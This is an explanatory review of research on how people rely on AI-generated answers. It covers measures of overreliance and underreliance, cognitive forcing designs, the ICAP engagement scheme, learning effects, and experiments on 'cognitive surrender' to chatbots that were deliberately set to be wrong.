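# How people's reliance on AI-generated information depends on how they engage with it

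## What reliance and cognitive engagement mean, and how they are measured

People who ask an AI system a question can accept the answer, check it, argue with it, or use it to develop their own understanding. Psychologists, education researchers and specialists in human–computer interaction call this mental work cognitive engagement. They study how it affects whether people follow wrong answers and what they understand afterwards. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which a program recommends a decision and a person makes the final choice, and some comes from students who write, code or revise with a chatbot. Researchers disagree about why engagement matters. Some think people accept an AI's answer unless something makes them stop and think, others that people check when checking is worth the effort, and still others that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount.

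Suppose two students in London ask a chatbot why summers are warm, and it wrongly answers that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The actual cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The first student copies the answer into her homework. The second asks how it can be true when Australia has its winter in July. He has done more mental work than she has, and has focused on why the answer should be true. The chatbot might then correct its mistake, or it might give a fluent explanation about ocean currents that leaves him more confident in the wrong answer than she ever was.

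### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on or adopting what an AI says. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. A student who copies a chatbot's answer just to meet a deadline may rely on the chatbot without trusting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 20 of them, researchers collected ratings of, for example, trust, confidence or usefulness, but the reviewers warn that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

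*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment showing that people's stated trust in an AI can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three times out of four, made suggestions. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale, and the researchers separately counted how often each person went along with the AI. People who reported more trust were more likely to name the AI's ingredient when it was wrong, but not when it was right. For the full decision, including the replacement, trust had no significant correlation with reliance.

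### Three users of the same AI

Overreliance is following an AI when it is wrong, and one can measure it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right; *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses a correct AI diagnosis, which could be fatal. A third measure, discrimination, combines the two by subtracting the share of wrong AI answers a person accepts from the share of right ones they accept. Someone who accepts every answer, or rejects every answer, scores zero.

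Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. User A accepts every answer. User B rejects and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also rejects 12 right ones and gets those questions wrong. User C rejects the same 10 wrong answers but only 5 right ones.

| User | Answers rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 100 − 100 = 0 points | 80 |
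| B | 22 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 85 − 50 = 35 points | 78 |
| C | 15 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 93.75 − 50 = 43.75 points | 85 |

B is the most critical of the three but has the lowest score, so being more critical does not necessarily mean judging better. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers people accepted would miss this, because B and C accepted the same number, far fewer than A. Studies often measure overreliance without underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, so at least five measured the first without the second.

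B tells good answers from bad much better than A, who does not try, but still scores two points lower because the AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones four to one. B loses more points by rejecting some of the 80 right answers than B gains by catching some of the 20 wrong ones. If the AI were right only half the time, B would score about 68 points and A 50. At these rates of acceptance and rejection, B does better than blind acceptance only while the AI's accuracy is below about 77%, and C only while it is below about 89%. The value of doubting an AI therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, and researchers need to redo the calculation before applying a finding about healthy scepticism from a weak system to a strong one.

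The example also overstates how well people correct the AI's mistakes, because B and C correct every wrong answer they reject, while real people often replace one mistake with another. Buçinca and colleagues found that when participants in the meal experiment saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, and the AI had the wrong ingredient, they followed it 64% of the time. They picked a different wrong ingredient 27% of the time and the right one 8% of the time.

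### Agreement is not always reliance

A person may accept an AI's answer because she had already reached it herself, so counting acceptances is not enough to measure reliance. Most researchers now ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. They can then count how often people drop a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found a procedure of this sort in 20 of their 22 experiments. But Buçinca and colleagues used the same first step as a form of cognitive forcing, meaning a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI output. If it does have that effect, the standard way of measuring reliance also changes it, and people using a chatbot at home, who are not asked for a first answer, may rely on it more than laboratory participants do.

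Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual ideal itself, according to which people should accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody facing a decision knows which case she is in; she can only judge the odds. The ideal also produces contradictions. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it looks as though she leaned on the AI too little. Yet researchers who go through the errors in such experiments often find that most came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which by the usual definition means that she leaned on it too much. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level only over the cases where the two disagree:

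reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They compare it with the level an ideal decision-maker would choose on the same information, and they split the lost score into two parts. A person suffers a reliance loss by siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall. She suffers a discrimination loss by siding with it in the wrong cases, even if the overall rate is right. (This loss is measured in points of the final score, unlike the simple subtraction in the table.)

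Suppose User B's own first answers differed from the AI's only on the 22 questions where B rejected the AI's answer. B's reliance level on Guo and colleagues' measure would then be zero, because B never sided with the AI when they disagreed. B would have scored 80 points by always switching to the AI's answer, and 90 by switching only in the 12 cases where the AI was right. The 10 wrong answers that B accepted count as overreliance in the table but not as reliance on this measure, because B already believed them. The table is better for showing how many of the AI's mistakes end up in people's decisions. Guo and colleagues' measure isolates the effect of the AI's advice, but it needs a record of what people thought beforehand, which most studies of ordinary chatbot use lack.

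Reliance is also harder to measure in essays and reports, because there is often no single answer to accept or reject. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story and measured how closely their text matched an AI suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and tone. Because people could arrive at the same phrases on their own, the researchers scored texts written without AI against the same suggestion as a baseline. Overlap above this baseline shows adoption, but it cannot show overreliance in this experiment because the researchers had checked all the suggestions for accuracy, so they contained no errors to follow.

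### How hard people think, and what about

Level of engagement is how much mental work a person does on an AI output, such as recalling, comparing, questioning or explaining it. Type of engagement is whether that work goes into getting an answer, checking it, or understanding why it holds. The student who asked about Australia differed from his classmate in both. Two people can also work equally hard at different things. For example, one might spend half an hour polishing the wording of a chatbot's paragraph while the other spends it checking whether the paragraph is true.

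Much of the research on level of engagement draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Psychologists illustrate the difference with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, gave 376 American adults four of them. When asked how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died, 84% of participants correctly answered 8 rather than subtracting to get 7. Only 35% recognized that a hole three feet deep, wide and long contains no dirt.

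Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people seldom examine each recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of how competent the system is and act on that, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve the impression even if nobody reads it. Fluent prose and a confident tone may have the same effect. In the same line of thought, Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of forming one's own. But a fast judgment can be sound and need not be cognitive surrender. Experts owe part of their skill to recognizing patterns quickly, as when a librarian spots an invented reference in two seconds, and Lau and colleagues point out that practice can turn checking into a habit that takes little effort.

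To classify types of engagement, education researchers often use ICAP (interactive, constructive, active, passive), a scheme that Chi and Wylie published in 2014. It sorts learning by what the learner visibly does. Passive learners only receive material, as when they read a text or watch a video. Active learners handle the material without adding to it. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) lists copying steps from a solution and picking a justification from a menu as examples, so "active" means less here than in everyday speech. Constructive learners produce something that was not in the material, such as a comparison or an explanation. In the interactive mode, two partners build on each other's ideas. *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026) adds that both must take turns and make mainly constructive contributions. Chi and Wylie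 predict that learning increases from passive to active to constructive to interactive.

*From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what this looks like with a chatbot. It classifies university students' conversations with AI assistants in a course platform as passive, active, constructive, interactive or off-task. "What is the correct answer?" counted as passive. A question about what the notation 1:N meant in a given database problem counted as active, since it concerned specific content but contained no reasoning. When a student argued that a higher price would lead suppliers to produce more, and asked whether that was right, this counted as constructive. In the interactive example, a student disputed the AI's proposed answer, pointed to a working query that contradicted the rule behind it, and suggested flagging the question. Of 829 conversations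 that included at least one message in the student's own words, 37% were passive, 27% active, 14% constructive and 13% interactive; the rest were off-task.

Researchers disagree about whether ICAP's top mode applies when the partner is a machine rather than a person. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, left it out of their scheme because they thought it fitted task-centred chatbot use badly. A more basic limit is that ICAP infers thinking from visible behaviour. Someone who silently reads a chatbot's answer, doubts it and works through a counterexample in her head would count as passive. ICAP also mixes level of engagement with type of engagement, because it ranks the modes by depth but defines each by what the learner does. So if students who use a chatbot constructively do better than those who use it passively, the result does not show whether they gained from thinking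 harder or from thinking about something else.

### What the measures of engagement miss

Time is the easiest thing to record, but it shows very little about what a person was doing. Jin and colleagues classify a student who retypes the AI's code character by character as just as passive as one who pastes it, though retyping takes many times longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly faster than those without it, but they scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a difference that completion times alone would not have shown.

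Counting messages or questions can be a misleading way to measure engagement, because a student can send them with little thought. The platform that Zhuang and colleagues studied has buttons that send a ready-made request, and in 1,894 of the 2,723 conversations they classified, the student typed nothing of their own. The researchers also counted how often students went back from the chat to their task, which was writing multiple-choice questions. This count had no clear relation to how fellow students rated the finished questions, but the ratings did differ by kind of engagement. After adjustment for factors such as the student's earlier ratings, the average was 4.33 out of 5 for students whose dialogue was constructive or interactive and 4.08 for those whose dialogue was passive or active. The difference is small and based on 98 questions, and it may exist because more committed students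 both talked to the AI differently and wrote better questions.

People can ask a chatbot a good question and then use the answer without thinking about it. Jin and colleagues followed 79 students who built a small web application with a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, and separately coded how students asked for help and what they did with the replies. In 44% of exchanges, students were passive at both stages, typically pasting an instruction into the chat and pasting the resulting code back. Scores on a ten-question test were about 0.6 points lower for each exchange in which a student asked a specific question and then copied the reply, and about 0.4 points higher for each one in which a student made a vague request but then adapted or experimented with the code. The other seven combinations showed no reliable relation to scores, and students chose their own way of working, so this evidence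 is only tentative. It does suggest that chat logs alone miss what students do with the replies, which may matter more than how they ask.

Questionnaires can measure things that logs cannot, such as motivation, but they depend on people describing themselves accurately. The most developed one for this purpose is the critical thinking in AI use scale by Lau and colleagues. People rate 13 statements, in three groups, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements cover verification, such as looking at the sources of AI content before relying on it. Four cover the motivation to understand how AI produces its answers, and four cover reflection on responsible use, including its effects on the environment and society. The total is the average of the three group scores, so people can raise their total by reflecting more on AI's environmental effects, even if they never check its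 facts.

To test whether the scale predicts behaviour, the researchers asked 191 adults to judge twelve statements, half of them true, in a chat window running on GPT-4o. Some statements came with a useful source link, and others with a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. People who scored one point higher on the scale judged about 7 percentage points more statements correctly. The relation is real but accounts for only 6% of the differences between people. It may also partly reflect decisiveness, because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer and the high scorers' advantage was clearest where the chatbot offered no usable source. Scores on the scale had no reliable relation to performance on the four puzzles about sheep, holes and the like. The researchers had not expected this, and thought the reason was that many participants had probably seen the puzzles before. The self-ratings of the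 students in the web programming course give another reason for caution. The students rated their metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, at 17 out of 21, but neither that rating nor their reported confidence and motivation was related to how they engaged with the chatbot in the logs.

Some researchers have tried to measure mental effort directly from brain activity. In the best-known attempt, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded 54 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, while they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remembered their own text poorly, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and the difficulty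 of reproducing the results. The recordings would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample, because people who let ChatGPT draft an essay do less composing, and that alone should change their brain activity. The recordings also do not show whether people checked the draft.

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Readers of this literature can easily mistake it for engagement. The usual questionnaire has 18 statements, including one about preferring complex problems to simple ones; Buçinca and colleagues used a four-statement version. The answers describe a person's general inclinations, not what she did with a particular AI answer. People high in need for cognition do tend to process information more deeply, and the trait has a correlation of 0.36 with the scale of Lau and colleagues, though most of the variation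 is not shared. The trait is useful for studying who benefits from a given design, but it is a poor substitute for observing whether people thought about the AI's answers.

### Performance with AI and understanding without it

User A scored 80 because the AI scored 80. The number contains no information about what A knows. Someone who hands part of a task to an outside tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, can produce excellent work and be unable to repeat any of it alone. For a person who will always have the tool and only needs the result, that may be perfectly acceptable. For a student or a trainee it defeats the purpose, and so researchers need two separate measurements. Fan writes the immediate output as Y, and unaided ability before and after a period of AI use as K₀ and K₁. Learning is then the difference:

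ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can be high whether ΔK is positive, zero or negative. Fan summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations.

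An unaided test, taken without AI after working with it, also has weaknesses. Jin and colleagues gave students the same ten multiple-choice questions before and directly after a 20-minute session, and the average score rose from 6 to 9. So many students scored near the maximum that the test could do little to distinguish between them. Because the questions were identical, students could also improve their scores by remembering answers as well as by understanding the material. Fan would also want the test to follow a delay and include unfamiliar problems.

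Fan also separates the interface that researchers assign from the thinking people do when they use it. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another can use a tutor that gives solutions to check her own. Researchers can randomly assign tutors, but not how much students think. Of the experiments Fan reviewed, three randomised the form of the assistance and none randomised the thinking. So when people in a trial who asked an AI for explanations learned more than those who asked it for text, both groups had chosen what to ask for, and the first group might have learned more anyway.

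## The view that people accept AI answers unless something makes them think

On this view, people accept an AI's answer by default because it arrives quickly, reads well and is usually right. They examine it only when something prompts them to, such as a delay, a contradiction or a financial stake in the result. This would explain why people accept wrong answers they could have corrected themselves. It would also explain why adding reasons to an AI's recommendations has helped so little, since people have to read the reasons to benefit from them. Buçinca and colleagues proposed one version of this view in 2021, for systems that recommend decisions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, proposed a more radical version for chatbots, in which the AI's answer replaces the person's own reasoning.

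### Rules of thumb about when to trust an AI

Explainable AI systems give reasons for their recommendations, and their designers hope that users will read the reasons and notice when they are bad. Buçinca and colleagues doubt that users do this, because judging every explanation takes effort, which people avoid. If people instead go by a rule of thumb, such as "it usually gets these right", a better explanation makes little difference unless something also gets them to read it.

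Buçinca and colleagues took their remedy from medicine. Many wrong diagnoses come from doctors who know enough but put the information together badly. Hospitals try to prevent this by having doctors use a checklist, pause before the diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Such cognitive forcing at the moment of decision improves diagnoses more than courses that warn doctors about bias beforehand, according to studies the researchers cite.

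For the meal experiment described earlier, the researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 199. Most of those excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not in the meal. Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The simulated AI was wrong on three of the 12, and the researchers made its mistakes look like failures of image recognition. It overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the next highest ingredient, which was always low in carbohydrates. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of salmon, rice and broccoli. Participants who looked at the plate themselves had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

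Two plain designs showed the suggestion immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but did not show them immediately. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the advice. In another condition, participants worked without AI.

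| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

In cases where the AI was wrong, people working alone scored 49%, people who saw its advice with plain explanations scored 8%, and people who saw it in forcing designs, which were meant to make them think, scored 27%. The 19-point gap between the last two groups is good evidence for the view, because both got the same advice and reasons, so the content of the explanations cannot account for it. But people in the forcing designs still scored far below those with no AI, and the three designs did not differ reliably from each other.

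Forcing did not improve performance over all the questions. Wrong advice came with a quarter of them, so a gain of 19 points there should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% of the time with forcing. Like User B in the earlier example, people caught more wrong answers with forcing but also rejected more right ones. Discrimination still rose from about 8 points to about 19. (These are rough estimates from rounded averages.) Both groups also scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting every suggestion. People were therefore rejecting a good deal of sound advice, so even the experiment that best supports the view does not fit its bluntest form, which is that people simply accept whatever the AI suggests.

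The results were weaker for the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement from a list of about ten. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. They made the best choice 3% of the time with plain explanations and 9% with forcing, compared with 18% with no AI.

The experiment also did not measure whether forcing made people think. Participants rated the task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.86 with plain explanations and 2.84 with forcing. If forcing had made them work much harder, one would expect a higher rating. The designs could have reduced overreliance in other ways. Participants with the button could answer without seeing the advice, and people who had already given an answer may have preferred to stick to it.

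### Who benefits from forcing, and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues expected a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). Average preference (3.62 against 3.78) and trust (3.72 against 3.91) were only slightly lower, and neither difference was statistically reliable. The trade-off was clearer in the correlations, where people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. Trusting it may have made them careless, but people who had noticed its mistakes also had good reason to trust it less.

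The researchers then split participants at the median for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. With plain explanations, people in the upper half chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half, the reverse of what one might expect. Both halves chose the right ingredient less than 10% of the time, so the lower half were no better at spotting the mistakes. They more often picked a different wrong ingredient.

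Forcing designs raised correct choices of the ingredient from 8% to 29% among the half of participants who most liked to think, and from 9% to 26% among the other half. Correct full decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, but only the first group's gain was reliable. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and they worry that it could widen the gap between them and others. Their data support this much more for the full decision than for the choice of ingredient. The participants who most liked to think also rated the forcing designs lower than the other designs for trust (3.56 against 3.89) and preference (3.44 against 3.75), while the other half trusted both kinds equally.

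### What people learn when the AI gives them the answer

If people skip an AI's explanations, they should also fail to learn from them. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) therefore measured learning as a sign of thinking, which they could not observe directly. Participants saw pairs of meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

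The researchers compared a simulated AI with two kinds of ordinary feedback. In one, participants learned only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also read a one-line explanation. To measure improvement, Gajos and Mamykina divided the rise in a person's score by the most it could have risen:

gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 70% correct has a gain of 0.4, which is the 20-point rise divided by the 50 points they could have gained. If the score fell, the researchers divided the fall by the first score instead. They ran a separate experiment for each AI design, with 221 to 268 people in each.

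| What the AI showed | Gain while the AI helped | Learning with the AI | Learning with right/wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people choose better at the time. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than those who heard only "right" or "wrong". When it gave only an explanation, they learned as much as those who got feedback with an explanation. A person who reads that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal that favours. A repeat of this experiment with new participants supported the same conclusions. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids. In one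 study, people who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got arrows showing where to turn, and learned more about the route.

The answer-first design is harder to fit into this view. Buçinca and colleagues had used it as one of their forcing designs, on the theory that it would make people curious about why the AI disagreed with them. If that curiosity had led people to examine the explanations, they should have learned from them, but they did not. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have thought harder about what they already knew and then accepted or rejected the AI's answer as a whole. If so, an interruption could reduce overreliance without getting people to engage with the AI's reasons, and it would matter what people are made to think about.

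The comparison with ordinary feedback supports the same conclusion. People in the feedback group also answered first and then read the same explanation, yet they learned about three times as much as the answer-first group. Unlike that group, they knew for certain whether they had been right, and the explanation did not come from an AI. Gajos and Mamykina consider both differences as possible causes, but their experiments cannot separate the two.

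Need for cognition mattered here too. With the explanation alone, people who scored high on it had a learning gain of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for people who scored low, while the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback. The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were told that it sometimes made mistakes, so the results do not show whether withholding the recommendation would protect anyone from a wrong explanation. The learning test also came within minutes. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other designs, so people may simply have looked where the arrows pointed.

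### Tri-System Theory and cognitive surrender

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast System 1 and a slow System 2, both inside a person's head. Shaw and Nave argue that this no longer describes how people reason when a chatbot is always available. Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, or artificial cognition, which lies outside the brain, runs automatically, draws on large amounts of data and responds to what the user does. It gives the user the ease of System 1 with what looks like the careful analysis of System 2, so they expect it to displace both.

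The theory distinguishes several routes from a question to an answer. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of the work but keeps reasoning about it. Someone splitting a restaurant bill might decide who owes what, let a chatbot do the arithmetic and notice if the total looks absurd. In cognitive surrender, the same person pastes in a photograph of the bill and pays whatever amount the chatbot gives. Shaw and Nave think a fluent, confident answer leads to surrender because it reduces the doubt that would normally trigger System 2. They also describe an extreme case, "autopilot", in which a person gives the question to the AI before forming any impression of their own.

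Shaw and Nave do not regard surrender as irrational in itself. In a call that The Capitol Forum published as *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that surrendering to the AI makes sense and saves time when it is right, as it often is. The worry is that when the AI is wrong, people do as badly as it does and do not realise it.

A dual-process theorist could say that AI doesn't need a system of its own, because a person who adopts a chatbot's answer is using System 1 to trust a source, much as she might trust a doctor. Shaw and Nave reply that older theories treat AI as a passive tool and don't address the moment-to-moment decision to delegate to it, trust it or overrule it. In the Capitol Forum call they added that no human expert is available at every hour on every subject, so deferring to AI takes much less effort than deferring to a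 person. This is a good reason to expect people to defer more to AI, but a weaker reason to think that deferring to it is a different mental process.

### Three experiments with a chatbot that was often wrong

To test the theory, Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles like the earlier ones about the sheep and the hole. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that few would remember the answers.

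People with AI access had a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle, which they could ignore or use to talk about anything. If they asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident justification. People could detect the wrong answers with simple arithmetic.

In the first experiment, conducted in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

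People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong advice. Part of the extra confidence was justified, because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. Overall, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 or 6 points more than people without it, but the gap in confidence was about twice as large.

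The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, and accuracy with the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. People with the time limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often and were no more likely to follow wrong advice. If people accept AI answers because they have not stopped to think, the limit should have made them accept more.

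Shaw and Nave stress a different result, for people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. Under time pressure, these people solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the advice was right, which made up for the lack of time, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. However, this group was self-selected, and its members trusted AI more and had a lower need for cognition than the other participants.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Together, the incentives and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, without making them reject more of the right advice. The table gives the results of all three experiments for the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

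| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or bonus | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Without a bonus and feedback, people hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. With them, they distinguished much better, so most of what was missing before cannot have been ability. Shaw and Nave conclude that consequences and error signals can switch System 2 back on. The same result would follow if people had simply decided that checking was now worth the trouble, which is close to the explanation for overreliance in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

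Bonuses and feedback also helped people who were working alone. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with the bonus and feedback and 42.4% without. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 45.5% with them and 30.7% without. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points for people who got the bonus and feedback and about 12 points for those who didn't. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that the bonus and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. People who got them rejected more of the wrong advice, but they were also more likely to get the right answer without the chatbot.

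The confidence results were similar to the earlier ones. People rated their confidence after every puzzle, before any feedback, and averaged 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 without it. They were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Still, the answers they were more confident in were more likely to be correct.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust. People with a higher need for cognition did better when the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, though, they tended to open the chat less often, and the trait had no reliable relation to what people did with wrong advice once they had it. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve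 unfamiliar problems, also resisted wrong advice better in the first experiment and in the pooled data. They may have been more inclined to check the advice, or they may have known the right answer.

### How much of the error the AI caused

The finding that people followed wrong advice four times out of five overstates the chatbot's influence. The planted answer was the mistake that the puzzles tempt people to make, so many participants would have given it without the chatbot. Someone who already thought "10 cents" and got the same answer from the chatbot counts as having followed it. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports on one version of the test in which 41.1% of people's unaided answers were the tempting mistake and 22.8% were other errors. If errors divided in the same way among the people who worked alone in the first experiment, about 35% of their answers would have matched the planted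 one. Shaw told the Capitol Forum that people generally give either the tempting answer or the right one, in which case the figure would be closer to 54%.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. Nave also singled out this comparison in the call. He pointed out that anyone who takes advice will do better with good advice than with bad, so the more telling result is that people did worse than they would have without AI. The 14-point fall covers all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, including those on which people didn't open the chat. If the chatbot affected people only when they consulted it, which they did 52.8% of the time, then every 100 consultations that produced wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers. That is a serious loss, but it is only a third of the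 80 cases in which people gave the chatbot's wrong answer.

Neither the fall in accuracy nor the follow rate measures surrender directly. The fall in accuracy leaves out anyone who let the chatbot do their thinking but would have been wrong anyway, and the follow rate includes anyone who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave pooled the data from 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first experiment, and sorted every case in which a person had consulted a faulty chatbot. They classed 73.2% as surrender because the person gave the AI's answer, and 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected it and was right. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one. These labels describe a state of mind, but the researchers assigned them from the final answer alone.

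People also chose when to open the chat, and probably did so more often on puzzles they found hard. This makes it unsafe to compare those who consulted the chatbot with those who did not, but it does not undermine the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. Shaw defended this design in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), arguing that researchers need to give people a real chatbot and let them use it as they please, because showing everyone an AI's answer would hide who chooses to ask and what they ask.

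Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided both problems in one experiment. They asked 853 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model Step 3.5 Flash almost always answered these wrongly, and its errors were not ones people would obviously make on their own. The wrong answers appeared automatically, so participants did not choose whether to see them. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27% of questions correctly, compared with 7% for those with it. The share of responses in which people declined to answer was 35% without AI and 1% with it.

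The 20-point loss means that unrequested wrong advice led some people to give up an answer they would otherwise have got right. But participants could only remember the colour of a football shirt or look it up, not work it out by reasoning, and many had little knowledge to check the AI's answer against. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people accept the answers they are shown, but weaker evidence that they do so instead of thinking.

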